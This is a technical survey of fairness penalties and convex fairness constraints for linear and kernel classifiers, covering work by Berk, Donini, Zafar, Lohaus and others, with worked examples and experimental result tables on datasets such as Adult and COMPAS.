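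For classification, Shi and colleagues warn that lowering the penalty may not narrow the gap in decisions. If everyone in group a has log-odds of 1 and everyone in group b has log-odds of 0.5, a cut-off at zero approves them all. Suppose a new model gives everyone in a log-odds of 0.1 and splits b evenly between 4 and −3.8. The groups' averages now match, but b's approval rate falls to 50%.

The penalty is also an estimate, since the group averages come from the same sample as the model. Confidence intervals for the coefficients that treat the penalty as known are typically too narrow when λ is large. Shi and colleagues derive intervals for streaming data that account for the uncertainty in the penalty. In simulations, these intervals contained the true values about as often as they should.

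### The Price of Fairness

Penalty values have different scales on different data sets, so Berk and colleagues normalise them. Let w* be the most accurate model without a fairness penalty. For α between 0 and 1, the Price of Fairness is

PoF(α) = (lowest ℓ(w) among models with f(w) ≤ α·f(w*)) / ℓ(w*).

A value of 1.25 at α = 0.25 means that cutting the penalty to a quarter of its original value raises the error by 25%. All three penalties are squared, so cutting the group penalty to a quarter halves the gap.

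The price of fairness depends heavily on the unconstrained model's error. In the two-weight example, if every model has an additional, unavoidable error of 1, halving the gap gives a price of 1.25. If the unavoidable error is only 0.1, the same change in the model gives a price of 3.5. The price can also be high when the unconstrained model was already nearly fair, because α measures relative improvement.

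Berk and colleagues computed the price, and the accuracy–fairness frontiers behind it, on six data sets:

| Data set | Records | Smaller group | Outcome | Protected attribute | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 32,561 | 10,771 | income above $50,000 | gender | logistic |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 227 | violent crime rate | race | linear |
| COMPAS | 3,373 | 1,455 | violent reoffending | race | logistic |
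| Default | 30,000 | 11,888 | credit card default | gender | logistic |
| Law School | 27,478 | 12,079 | passing the bar exam | gender | logistic |
| Sentencing | 5,969 | 385 | length of sentence | gender | linear |

They trained single models, which did not use the protected attribute for prediction, and separate models, which had different weights for each group. They obtained test results by ten-fold cross-validation and measured accuracy by squared error, even for logistic regression.

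Berk and colleagues approximated the penalties in their experiments by drawing a random sample of cross-group pairs twice the size of the smaller group. For Communities and Crime, that is 454 pairs out of about 400,000. Using more pairs did not improve the frontiers much, and with the individual penalty it made the logistic regression solver unstable. Because of instability and running time, the researchers also used random samples of 30–50% of the records on the three largest data sets, repeated three times.

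The trade-off between accuracy and fairness differed greatly between data sets. With the individual penalty, accuracy fell at a roughly constant rate as fairness improved on Adult, Communities and Crime, Law School and Sentencing. On COMPAS and Default, accuracy hardly fell at first, but beyond a certain point it fell sharply. The Price of Fairness was low on COMPAS and Sentencing, but climbed steadily on Communities and Crime and on Law School. It was higher for individual fairness than for group fairness on most data sets, but on Default it was more stable for individual fairness.

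Fitting separate models for each group barely improved the frontiers, and sometimes worsened them. In theory separate models cannot do worse, because both can be set equal to the single model. Berk and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting, since cross-validation chose a larger γ for separate models, which removed much of their extra flexibility. With normalised penalties, however, some differences were large. Separate models had a much lower price of group fairness on Law School, while the single model had a much lower price of individual fairness on Adult. These results cover only linear and logistic regression, and Berk and colleagues acknowledge that linear models predict poorly on some of these data sets. Using group membership might help a more flexible model more, or less.

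The study compared the penalties only with one another. Later researchers tested them against reductions and convex constraints.

### Counts, categories and more than two groups

*Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (Do, Putzel and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to generalised linear models, which also cover counts and outcomes with several categories. Such a model computes a linear score w·x and passes it through a fixed curve to get the prediction. In logistic regression, the curve turns log-odds into probabilities.

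Do and colleagues want people with the same outcome to have the same average prediction in every group. The squared gap between average predictions is not convex in general, because of the curve. They therefore penalise the linear scores, using

E[(w·x − w·x′)²],

averaged over all pairs of groups and all outcomes, where x and x′ are the features of random people from the two groups with the same outcome. The squared gap in average predictions is at most this quantity multiplied by the average squared slope of the curve. The logistic curve has a slope of at most 1/4. An expected squared difference of 0.16 in log-odds therefore keeps the gap in average probability below 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

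This is nearly Berk's individual penalty. The main difference is that Do and colleagues average within each outcome, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. For continuous outcomes, they sort people into bins of equal size, each with at least one member of every group, and compare people within each bin.

The expected squared difference is the sum of two parts:

(gap in average score)² + variance of w·x − w·x′.

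Only the first part measures a difference between groups. If the scores in both groups have the same distribution with variance 1, the gap is 0 but the penalty is 2. Do and colleagues state that their penalty vanishes in the limit when the groups' features have identical distributions. For randomly matched pairs, this holds only if the features do not vary. Their penalty therefore also shrinks models that treat the groups alike, and a large λ pushes the model towards a constant.

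They avoided sampling pairs by computing the matrix of the quadratic form once, before training. For Adult, with 45,222 records, this took 7 seconds and the optimisation another 9. They could have computed the matrix with less work, in one pass through the data, because the average of (x − x′)(x − x′)ᵀ over all pairs equals the sum of the two groups' covariance matrices plus the outer product of the difference in means with itself. The instability that Berk and colleagues encountered when using many pairs probably resulted from how they set up the problem for the solver.

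On 11 benchmark data sets, the method was generally among the best linear methods at lowering disparity without losing much accuracy. The main comparison measured gaps in log-likelihood, which the penalty is designed to bound, but other measures gave mostly similar results. One task was to predict how many daily activities respondents to a US health survey needed help with. Without a penalty, the squared error was 1.75 times as high for non-Hispanic Black respondents as for non-Hispanic white ones, and 1.61 times as high for Hispanic respondents. On this task, the penalty gave a range of trade-offs between accuracy and disparity.

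Recent work varies what the penalty compares. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) replaces pairs with

(λ/n)·‖f − Pf‖²,

where f is the list of all n predictions and the matrix P combines them into a reference value for each person. For a linear model this is again a convex quadratic in the weights.

*Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) combines the penalty with the reduction. Its objective has a separate penalty weight for each group, multiplied by the group's size and its disparity in true positive rates. The objective is convex but has no closed-form solution, so the researchers adapt the 2018 reduction, replacing the Lagrange multipliers with the chosen penalty weights. This extends the penalty to models such as decision trees, to which Berk's quadratic formulas would not apply.

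### Shrinking the effect of the protected attribute

Scutari, Panero and Proissl (2021), in *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty*, let the model use the protected attributes S but limit their influence:

1. Regress every other feature on S and keep the residuals U, which are uncorrelated with S.
2. Predict the outcome as Sα + Uβ.
3. Fit α and β by least squares with an added penalty λ‖α‖², which leaves β alone.

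They measure unfairness by the share of the predictions' variance that comes from S,

R = Var(Sα) / (Var(Sα) + Var(Uβ)),

and the user sets a limit r on it. Since S and U are uncorrelated, changing λ has no effect on β. R falls steadily as λ grows, and a one-dimensional search finds the λ that meets the limit. This spares the user the usual trial and error with λ.

If a single protected attribute has variance 1, and Var(Uβ) is 9 and Var(Sα) is 3 without a penalty, then R is 25%. A limit of 10% requires Var(Sα) = 1, so α must shrink to 58% of its original value. Ridge regression multiplies α by n/(n + λ), which gives λ ≈ 0.73n, or about 730 for 1,000 records.

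At r = 0 the predictions are uncorrelated with S, which Scutari and colleagues equate with statistical parity, but this guarantees only equal mean predictions across groups. The method also needs S for every new applicant, even at r = 0, because the residuals depend on it.

The same construction works for generalised linear models, with deviance (a measure of misfit based on the likelihood) in place of variance. Scutari and colleagues also sketch a version for individual fairness, modelled on Berk's penalty. However, their example weights each pair of people by |y_i − y_j|, so pairs with very different outcomes count most, which reverses Berk's idea of comparing people with similar outcomes.

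On six data sets, their models predicted at least as well as two earlier methods at the same level of fairness. They also ran a small comparison with Fairlearn's version of the 2018 reduction, using logistic regression:

| Data set | F1 score, reduction | F1 score, ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.679 | 0.689–0.703 |
| Adult | 0.581 | 0.614–0.649 |

This is weak evidence for the ridge penalty. The researchers ran the reduction with only one slack, 0.1, and otherwise default settings, but they reported results for the ridge penalty over a range of limits on R. The two methods did not have to meet the same fairness target. On Adult, the reduction protected only sex, while the ridge models protected sex and age. On a third data set, the reduction did not converge.

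Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, adapt this kind of model to data without a recorded protected attribute. They estimate each person's probability of belonging to each hidden group from other features, remove the part of the features that these probabilities explain, and then fit a constrained linear or penalised logistic regression. They report much smaller disparities with a modest loss of accuracy. For regression, they try several estimates of the hidden groups and keep the one that gives the most accurate predictions. This favours groupings that can be equalised with little loss of accuracy, which may not be the groups that a regulator wants to protect.

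### When a penalty changes the best prediction

Some fairness penalties matter only because models are imperfect. Finocchiaro (2023), in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*, considers an idealised decision-maker who knows every applicant's probability of repaying and can choose any set of decisions. Under mild conditions, a penalty leaves the optimal decisions unchanged for all possible probabilities only if the penalty taken alone has the same optimal decisions as the loss. (The other possibility is a penalty that has no effect at all.)

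A penalty version of bounded group loss passes this test because it only reweights the loss. A calibration penalty also passes. Both help when a limited model can improve accuracy on one group only by reducing it on another. Penalties on gaps in approval rates or false positive rates fail the test, so they can change decisions even with perfect knowledge.

Take two applicants from different groups, with repayment probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. The most accurate decision is to approve only the first. Now minimise

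(1 − λ)·(average error) + λ·|difference in approval rates|.

Approving only the first applicant gives a penalized loss of 0.35(1 − λ) + λ, and approving both gives 0.45(1 − λ). Approving both is better once λ exceeds about 0.09. If the second applicant's probability were 0.6, approving both would be best even at λ = 0, so the penalty would not change the decision.

Berk's penalties have no such threshold. The loss is flat at its minimum, but a squared penalty has a slope wherever it is above zero, so even a tiny λ moves the weights slightly. Whether this changes any decisions depends on how many scores are close to the cut-off.

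Finocchiaro's experiments with linear classifiers partly match the theory. In a German lending data set, 72.8% of applicants aged 25 or over and 57.8% of younger ones had good credit. Both rates are above one half, so the average member of each group gets the same decision with or without a penalty. No penalty significantly reduced disparity at any value of λ. In a heart disease data set, the rates were 75% and 44.9%, on opposite sides of one half. The penalties on demographic parity and false positive rates reduced disparity there, but accuracy tended to fall once λ exceeded 0.3.

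## Convex constraints on group risks

A convex method can also limit disparity with a constraint instead of a penalty. Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018) built such a method for classification in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*. Empirical risk minimisation is ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, or risk. Their version also limits how much the risk may differ between groups.

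### Equal risk for good borrowers

In this section a label of +1 marks someone who repaid and −1 someone who defaulted. The model f gives each applicant a score, and the bank approves those with a positive score. The risk on positive examples in group g is

L⁺_g(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | Y = +1, A = g],

and a model is ε-fair if

|L⁺_a(f) − L⁺_b(f)| ≤ ε.

With 0-1 loss, which counts every wrong decision as 1, L⁺_g is the share of good borrowers in group g whom the bank refuses. If the bank refuses 10% of good borrowers in one group and 25% in the other, its model is ε-fair only for ε of at least 0.15. At ε = 0, the condition is equal opportunity. Adding the same condition for people who defaulted gives equalized odds.

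Unlike bounded group loss, ε-fairness caps the difference between the groups' risks rather than the level of each.

### The risk and fairness bounds

The training data give only estimates of these risks. Let B(n) be a bound such that, with probability at least 1 − δ over n training records, every candidate model's training risk is within B(n) of its true risk. For linear models with bounded weights and most common convex losses, B(n) shrinks like 1/√n.

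Write n⁺_a and n⁺_b for the numbers of positive examples in the two groups. Donini and colleagues loosen the limit on the training data from ε to ε + B(n⁺_a) + B(n⁺_b). Let f̂ be the model with the lowest training risk within this limit, and f* the best ε-fair model on the whole population. With probability at least 1 − 6δ, both of these hold:

L(f̂) ≤ L(f*) + 2B(n), and

|L⁺_a(f̂) − L⁺_b(f̂)| ≤ ε + 2[B(n⁺_a) + B(n⁺_b)].

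The proof depends on the loosened limit, which makes f* very likely to satisfy the constraints on the training sample. When it does, f̂ can't have a higher training risk than f*, because f̂ has the lowest training risk of all models that satisfy them. The true risk of f̂ can then exceed that of f* only through the sampling errors of the two models, which are at most B(n) each.

As with the reduction, the fairness bound depends on the smallest group, but here only on its positive examples. Suppose a bank has 10,000 records, 5% of them from a minority, and 60% of the minority and 80% of the majority repaid their loans. The minority then has 300 positive examples and the majority 7,600. If B(n) were 1/√n, which is optimistic, the extra risk would be at most 0.02, but the extra disparity could reach 0.14.

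In their experiments, Donini and colleagues set the training limit to 0 and added no slack. A fairness bound still holds, but the risk bound does not, because the best fair model rarely has exactly equal risks on a finite sample.

### From refusals to average scores

The bounds assume that the algorithm finds the exact minimiser. With 0-1 loss it generally can't, because both the error and the constraint are step functions. Donini and colleagues replace each with a different surrogate.

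The objective uses hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)). It is convex and never smaller than 0-1 loss, so a model with a low average hinge loss also makes few errors.

The constraint contains the absolute difference between two risks, so it uses the linear loss (1 − y·f(x))/2, which makes the difference linear and its absolute value convex. Hinge loss would not work because the difference between two convex functions is usually not convex. For a good borrower, the linear loss is (1 − f(x))/2, so the difference in risk between the groups is half the difference in their average scores.

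For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the average score of a group's good borrowers is w·u_g, where u_g is the list of their average features. With u = u_a − u_b, the whole problem becomes

minimise Σ_i max(0, 1 − y_i·(w·x_i)) + λ‖w‖² subject to |⟨w, u⟩| ≤ ε,

where ⟨w, u⟩ is the inner product w·u. (The paper drops the factor of ½, so ε is now a limit on the gap in average scores.) Without the constraint, this is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier. The constraint adds two linear inequalities, which standard solvers can handle. The model is deterministic and takes one training run for each setting of λ and ε.

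### A worked example

At ε = 0, w must be orthogonal to u, so the model cannot give any weight to the direction in which the two groups' good borrowers differ on average. A synthetic data set from the 2018 paper shows the effect. It has two features and four clusters, one for each combination of group and label. The training set has 200 positive examples from group b and 1,000 examples in each of the other three clusters.

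| Cluster | Average features | Score −x₁ − x₂ | Score x₁ − 3x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, positive | (−1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| a, negative | (1, 1) | −2 | −2 |
| b, positive | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | 2 |
| b, negative | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 | −1 |

The score −x₁ − x₂ suits group a, which has most of the positive examples. It separates a's clusters well but places b's positives on the boundary. The difference between the two groups' positive averages is u = (−1.5, −0.5). For the weights (−1, −1), ⟨w, u⟩ is 2, so this model violates the constraint ⟨w, u⟩ = 0. The weights (1, −3) satisfy it, since −1.5 + 1.5 = 0, and they give the positives in both groups an average score of 2. With two features, every other solution is a multiple of these weights.

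The clusters are normal distributions with a variance of 0.8 in group a and 0.5 in group b, so one can calculate the true positive rates. With a cut-off of zero, they are 94% and 50% for the first score and 76% and 81% for the second. The gap falls from 44 points to 5 but doesn't vanish, because a's scores are more spread out than b's. The fair score also has a higher error rate, about 26% compared with 12%.

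### Removing one feature

For a linear model at ε = 0, the user can build the constraint into the data and then train any ordinary linear learner. Pick a feature i for which u_i is not zero and solve ⟨w, u⟩ = 0 for its weight:

w_i = −Σ_{j≠i} w_j·u_j/u_i.

Substituting this into the score gives

Σ_j w_j·x_j = Σ_{j≠i} w_j·(x_j − x_i·u_j/u_i).

The user therefore drops feature i and replaces every other feature x_j with x_j − x_i·u_j/u_i. Any linear model trained on the new features satisfies the constraint.

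In the example, u₁ = −1.5 and u₂ = −0.5. Dropping x₁ leaves the single feature x₂ − x₁/3, which averages −2/3 among the positives in both groups. A weight of −3 on this feature recovers the score x₁ − 3x₂. The dropped feature still influences the score, but its weight is now determined by the other weights.

*Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints* (2018) prints the ratio upside down, as u_i/u_j. In the example, this would give x₂ − 3x₁, which averages 2 for a's positives and −2 for b's. A reviewer questioned the ratio before the paper appeared, in a review published on the paper's NIPS page, and Oneto and Chiappa print it correctly in their later account.

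The same reviewer asked whether the choice of i matters. Donini and colleagues pick the feature with the largest |u_i|, which keeps all the ratios between −1 and 1. Any feature with a nonzero u_i gives the same set of possible models, but training may produce a different one because the ridge term λ‖w‖² now covers only the remaining weights. In the example, this term is 9 for the fair model instead of 1 + 9 = 10.

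Projection avoids this discrepancy. It keeps all the features but subtracts from each record its component along u:

x − (⟨x, u⟩/‖u‖²)·u.

The average positive example then becomes (0.2, −0.6) in both groups, and an ordinary SVM trained on the projected records solves the original constrained problem exactly.

Projection also works with kernels. A kernel κ(x, t) measures the similarity of two records and lets a linear method fit curved boundaries, by acting as an inner product in a larger space of features. Let s(x) be the average similarity of x to a's positives minus its average similarity to b's. The fair kernel is

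κ(x, t) − s(x)·s(t)/‖u‖²,

and the user never has to write out the features of the larger space.

### When the protected attribute is a feature

Suppose the data include a feature that is 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b. Its entry in u is 1, so the constraint fixes its weight at −Σ_j w_j·u_j, where the sum runs over the other features. The model can then keep its other weights and cancel the gap by adding a constant to every score in group a. In the example, it could keep the score −x₁ − x₂ and subtract 2 for everyone in group a. This amounts to a separate cut-off for each group. Without the group feature, the model has to change the weights of other features, as in the table above.

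With k groups, equal average scores require k − 1 orthogonality constraints, each comparing one group with the first. Each constraint reduces a linear model's degrees of freedom by one, as removing a feature would.

Oneto and Chiappa also describe a version for several prediction tasks at once. It learns a short list of features shared by all the tasks and requires the groups' averages on these features to match in each task's data. Any linear model built on these features then gives the groups equal average scores on those tasks. If new tasks come from the same source as the training tasks, the expected mismatch on a new task exceeds the average training mismatch by an amount that shrinks roughly like 1/√T, where T is the number of training tasks.

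### The covariance constraint

The closest predecessor of this method came from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*. They wanted classifiers that satisfy the 80% rule, a guideline that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. Under this rule, the approval rate of one group should be at least 80% of the other's. The ratio of approval rates is not convex in the weights, so they limit the covariance between the protected attribute and the score instead:

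|(1/n)·Σ_i (A_i − Ā)·(w·x_i)| ≤ c,

where A_i is 0 or 1 and Ā is its average. If p is the share of people with A = 1, this covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap between the groups' average scores. The constraint is therefore a limit on ⟨w, u⟩ with u taken over all applicants, and it aims at demographic parity. Calculated over good borrowers only, it would be the constraint of Donini and colleagues up to a constant factor.

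Like the penalty of Shi and colleagues, this constraint protects small minorities less because it depends on the groups' shares of the population. With a limit of 0.01, average scores can differ by 0.04 between groups of equal size, and by 0.21 when one group makes up 5% of the population.

Zafar and colleagues observed on two data sets that lower covariance came with more equal approval rates, but they had no formula connecting the two. On the Adult data set they also protected race, and parity failed for the category "Other", which made up 0.8% of the records. In a data set of 41,188 bank clients, the task was to predict who would subscribe to a term deposit, and the protected attribute was whether a client was between 25 and 60. The constrained classifiers reached parity only by rejecting younger and older clients whom the unconstrained model had accepted, which a bank looking for customers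 would probably not want.

They therefore offer the reverse formulation, which minimises the absolute covariance while keeping the training loss at most (1 + γ) times that of the unconstrained model. The user can also set a loss limit for each person, for example so that nobody in a chosen group loses an approval. In the experiments, this protection reduced accuracy at a given ratio of approval rates.

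To constrain error rates, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, replace the score in the covariance with min(0, y·(w·x)). This is zero for people whom the model classifies correctly and negative for everyone else, so the covariance compares how badly the model misclassifies each group. To target true positive rates, they count only positive examples. The constraint mixes convex and concave terms, so the problem needs a specialised solver. Donini and colleagues gave up this direct focus on errors to get a convex problem.

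### Regression and continuous attributes

Equal opportunity presupposes two outcomes and distinct groups. Oneto, Donini and Pontil (2019), in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization*, extend the method to real-valued outcomes and to protected attributes such as age or income. The user divides the outcome into K intervals and the attribute into Q. Let P_{k,q} be the share of people with an outcome in interval k and an attribute in interval q whose prediction also falls in interval k. A model is fair if

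(1/(KQ²))·Σ_k Σ_{p,q} |P_{k,p} − P_{k,q}| ≤ ε,

where p and q both run over all Q attribute intervals. With two outcomes and two groups, exact equality gives equalized odds.

The criterion counts only predictions in the correct interval. If the model puts 60% of men and 60% of women in the right interval, but its errors are all overestimates for men and all underestimates for women, the criterion shows no disparity.

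The shares are step functions again, so Oneto and colleagues use the linear loss in the constraint. For each outcome interval, they compare the average predictions for people in different attribute intervals:

Σ_k Σ_{p,q} |⟨w, u_{k,p} − u_{k,q}⟩| ≤ ε,

where u_{k,q} holds the average features of the people in outcome interval k and attribute interval q. Each term is the absolute value of a linear function of w, so the sum is convex. This version would notice the opposite errors of the men and women above, because it compares average predictions. Using a single interval for all outcomes reduces it to equal average predictions across groups.

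The method treats everyone within an interval as alike, so the choice of intervals depends on which differences matter in the application. Oneto and colleagues tested it on records of 5,000 students at the University of Genoa, predicting average grades at the end of the first semester. They argue that a difference of less than 5% of the mark range is no evidence of mistreatment. When family finances were the protected attribute, they used the five income brackets that determine tuition fees. For the Communities and Crime dataset, they divided the percentage of black residents into five equal ranges.

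Intervals also introduce arbitrary boundaries. Two students who earn almost the same amount are in different groups if a bracket limit falls between their incomes, while students at opposite ends of a bracket are in the same group.

More intervals make the constraint stricter and harder to estimate. At ε = 0 there are K(Q − 1) linear conditions on w, or 40 for ten outcome intervals and five attribute intervals. If these conditions are independent, a linear model with 40 or fewer features can only predict a constant. The same intervals split Communities and Crime into 50 cells, with an average of about 40 communities in each. The fairness bound sums a sampling term over all cells, so sparse cells dominate it. In the experiments with two groups, increasing the number of outcome intervals from 10 to 20 raised the prediction error by 45–69%.

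### The 2018 experiments

Donini and colleagues tested their classifier on five data sets:

| Data set | Records | Features | What the model predicts | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 452 | 279 | irregular heartbeat | gender |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 10 | reoffending | ethnicity |
| Adult | 45,222 | 12 | income above $50,000 | gender |
| German | 1,700 | 20 | good or bad credit | being foreign |
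| Drug | 1,885 | 11 | ever having used heroin | ethnicity |

The experiments included only data sets on which an ordinary SVM had a gap in true positive rates above 0.1, so they don't show how the constraint performs when the initial gap is small.

To choose settings such as the ridge weight, they first found the highest accuracy that any setting achieved in ten-fold cross-validation. Then, among all settings with at least 90% of that accuracy, they picked the one with the smallest gap in true positive rates. Applying the same procedure to an ordinary SVM shows how much of the improvement comes from tuning alone.

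The baselines were the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues and the 2016 method of Zafar and colleagues. These are the results for linear models that use the protected attribute, with accuracy first and the gap in true positive rates second:

| Data set | SVM | SVM, two-step tuning | Post-processing | Zafar and colleagues | Fair SVM (ε = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 0.79 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.13 | 0.74 / 0.07 | 0.71 / 0.03 | 0.79 / 0.04 |
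| COMPAS | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.75 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.10 | 0.76 / 0.04 |
| Adult | 0.81 / 0.14 | 0.80 / 0.13 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.78 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.01 |
| German | 0.71 / 0.17 | 0.69 / 0.11 | 0.61 / 0.15 | 0.62 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.05 |
| Drug | 0.81 / 0.44 | 0.81 / 0.41 | 0.77 / 0.22 | 0.69 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.05 |

The constraint removed most of the gap on every data set. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.17 to 0.04 while accuracy stayed at 0.76. On Adult, the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.01 while accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.77. Tuning alone did little to reduce the gap except on German. Zafar and colleagues' method produced slightly smaller gaps on Arrhythmia and Drug, but its accuracy was 8 and 10 points lower.

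About three quarters of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone has an accuracy of about 0.75. It also has no gap, because its true positive rate is zero in both groups. The two-step procedure would accept this model, since its accuracy is above 90% of 0.81, which is 0.73. The fair linear model's accuracy of 0.77 is not much better, and the results include the gap between the true positive rates but not the rates themselves. Part of the improvement on Adult may therefore come from identifying fewer high earners in both groups. The German result is open to a similar doubt, because about 70% of applicants in the standard version of that data set have good credit.

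The kernel version gives stronger evidence. On Adult, it reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.01 while accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81, which is still well above the accuracy of a constant prediction. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.18 to 0.05 and accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.73.

The linear constraint still helped when the protected attribute was not a feature, but less on some data sets. The gap fell from 0.13 to 0.07 on COMPAS and from 0.25 to 0.10 on Drug, with no change in accuracy on either. This fits the earlier analysis, in which a model that takes the group as an input can cancel the gap with a single adjustment.

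The post-processing results on COMPAS look surprisingly poor, with lower accuracy and a wider gap. In the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, post-processing made disparity indistinguishable from zero. Those experiments used different base learners and also covered equalized odds, but the contrast is large enough to call for caution about the fair SVM's lead over post-processing.

Donini and colleagues also combined the feature transformation with the lasso, a linear method that sets many weights to zero. On the Arrhythmia dataset, the gap fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and accuracy from 0.79 to 0.77. With half the training data, the ordinary lasso's gap grew to 0.15, while the fair version's stayed at 0.03.

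The paper cites the reduction but does not include it in its experiments. One NIPS reviewer expected that methods that tackle the non-convex problem directly, with richer models such as decision forests, might achieve both better accuracy and smaller gaps. The reviewer called this an important benchmark.

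## Where each family approximates

An exact method would minimise the number of wrong decisions subject to a limit on the gap in decisions between groups. Both quantities are step functions. Convex methods replace both with surrogates, so a model can satisfy the constraint used in training and still make unfair decisions. Reductions measure disparity on the decisions themselves but approximate in the base learner, which should find the classifier with the lowest weighted error but in practice minimises a surrogate for that error.

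### Equal averages, unequal approval rates

Suppose a bank approves everyone with a positive score, and each of two groups has four good borrowers:

| Group | Scores | Average | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.3 | 0 | 75% |
| b | −0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.3 | 0 | 25% |

In each group, one large score balances three small ones, so the averages are equal. The model therefore satisfies the linear constraint exactly, even though the approval rates differ by 50 points.

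The constraint also does not depend on the cut-off. Adding 0.2 to every score leaves the gap in averages at zero but changes the approval rates to 75% and 100%. Adding 0.4 makes both rates 100%.

*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives the linear constraint from bounds on the step function. If all scores lie between −M and M, the decision for a score u (1 or 0) is at most 1 + u/M and at least u/M. Averaging over the groups gives

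gap in approval rates ≤ 1 + (gap in average scores)/M.

With equal averages, the bound is 1, which every model meets. A tighter bound is impossible without further assumptions. If one group has 99 scores of 0.01 and one of −0.99, and the other group has the same scores with the signs reversed, both averages are 0 but the approval rates are 99% and 1%.

### When the linear constraint is enough

Donini and colleagues give a condition under which the linear constraint does control the gap in true positive rates. Let sign(f(x)) be 1 for an approval and −1 for a refusal, and define

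Δ̂ = ½ · Σ_g |average of sign(f(x)) − f(x) over the good borrowers in group g|.

Then

gap in true positive rates ≤ ½ · (gap in average scores) + Δ̂.

This holds because a group's approval rate is (1 + its average sign)/2. The gap in rates is therefore half the gap in average signs, and replacing signs with scores changes it by at most Δ̂. In the example, the average signs are 0.5 and −0.5 and both average scores are 0, so Δ̂ is 0.5 and the bound equals the true gap. The approximation is close when each group's average score is close to its average sign, even if individual scores are far from 1 or −1.

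A user can compute Δ̂ for any trained model from the same records used for the constraint. Donini and colleagues report values of 0.03 on Arrhythmia and Drug, 0.04 on COMPAS, 0.05 on German and 0.06 on Adult. If the groups' average scores are equal, a Δ̂ of 0.06 limits the gap in true positive rates on those records to 6 percentage points.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, object that the condition is non-convex, which makes it hard to impose during training. Donini and colleagues check it only after training a model, when they could compute the true gap directly by counting approvals. Δ̂ helps explain why the constraint worked on those data sets, but it gives no assurance that the constraint will work on others.

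### Too relaxed to be fair

Lohaus and colleagues argue that linear constraints are especially unreliable for flexible models. Such a model can equalise the average scores by moving a few people's scores a long way, which changes very few decisions. They trained classifiers with an RBF kernel, which can fit highly curved boundaries, on a sample of 1,000 training records from Adult. Tightening the fairness tolerance had no effect on the gap in approval rates unless strong regularisation kept the model simple.

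They also examined two non-linear relaxations. Zafar and colleagues' constraint for error rates follows the true gap more closely than the linear relaxation does, but it is not convex. A 2019 method by Yongkai Wu, Lu Zhang and Xintao Wu stays convex by using one surrogate to limit the gap from above and another from below. On a synthetic data set, no model could satisfy both limits with tolerances of 1.13 or less, even though a gap in approval rates can never exceed 1.

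The main experiments covered six data sets, with a tolerance of zero and without the protected attribute as a feature. The table gives some of the test results for demographic parity, averaged over ten repetitions. Each cell shows the gap in approval rates, the gap in average scores and the error. The linear constraint is the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, and SearchFair is Lohaus and colleagues' own method.

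| Data set and kernel | No constraint | Linear constraint | SearchFair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, linear | 0.25 / 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.42 / 0.19 |
| Dutch census, linear | 0.17 / 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.23 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.23 |
| Dutch census, RBF | 0.16 / 0.50 / 0.19 | 0.13 / 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.03 / 0.23 |
| Adult, RBF | 0.21 / 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.02 / 0.18 | 0.01 / 0.02 / 0.24 |
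| Communities and Crime, RBF | 0.67 / 2.64 / 0.14 | 0.45 / 0.22 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.06 / 0.32 |

On CelebA, where the task was to predict whether a celebrity is smiling, the constraint almost eliminated the gap in average scores but reduced the gap in approval rates only from 0.25 to 0.21. SearchFair's model had nearly equal approval rates despite a gap of 0.42 in average scores. A small gap in average scores was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for nearly equal approval rates. On the Dutch census, the constraint worked well with a linear kernel and poorly with the RBF kernel.

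SearchFair minimises

loss + λ·R(f) + β·‖f‖²,

where R is a convex approximation of the signed gap and β sets the strength of the regularisation. Under some technical conditions, the true gap of the resulting model changes continuously with λ. If one value of λ produces a model that favours group a and another a model that favours group b, some value in between produces a gap of exactly zero. SearchFair looks for it by binary search, halving the interval according to the sign of the gap in actual decisions. Ten halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 determine λ to within about 0.001.

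The guarantee covers only fairness. SearchFair's error on Adult was 0.24, the same as a constant classifier's, and its error on Communities and Crime was 0.32, close to the constant classifier's 0.34. A non-convex method by Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan was about as fair as SearchFair.

Tuning explains part of the contrast with Donini and colleagues' good results. For the results in the table, Lohaus and colleagues chose the regularisation and kernel settings for accuracy alone. When they switched to Donini and colleagues' two-step procedure, which picks the fairest settings among the reasonably accurate ones, the linear constraints were as fair as SearchFair on most data sets. With a linear kernel, they still failed on CelebA and, for equal opportunity, on Adult. Lohaus and colleagues object that such tuning makes it unclear whether the constraint or the choice of settings produced the fairness.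 But in Donini and colleagues' experiments, tuning alone removed little of the gap on most data sets, so the linear constraint seems to contribute to fairness, though it also seems to need careful tuning.

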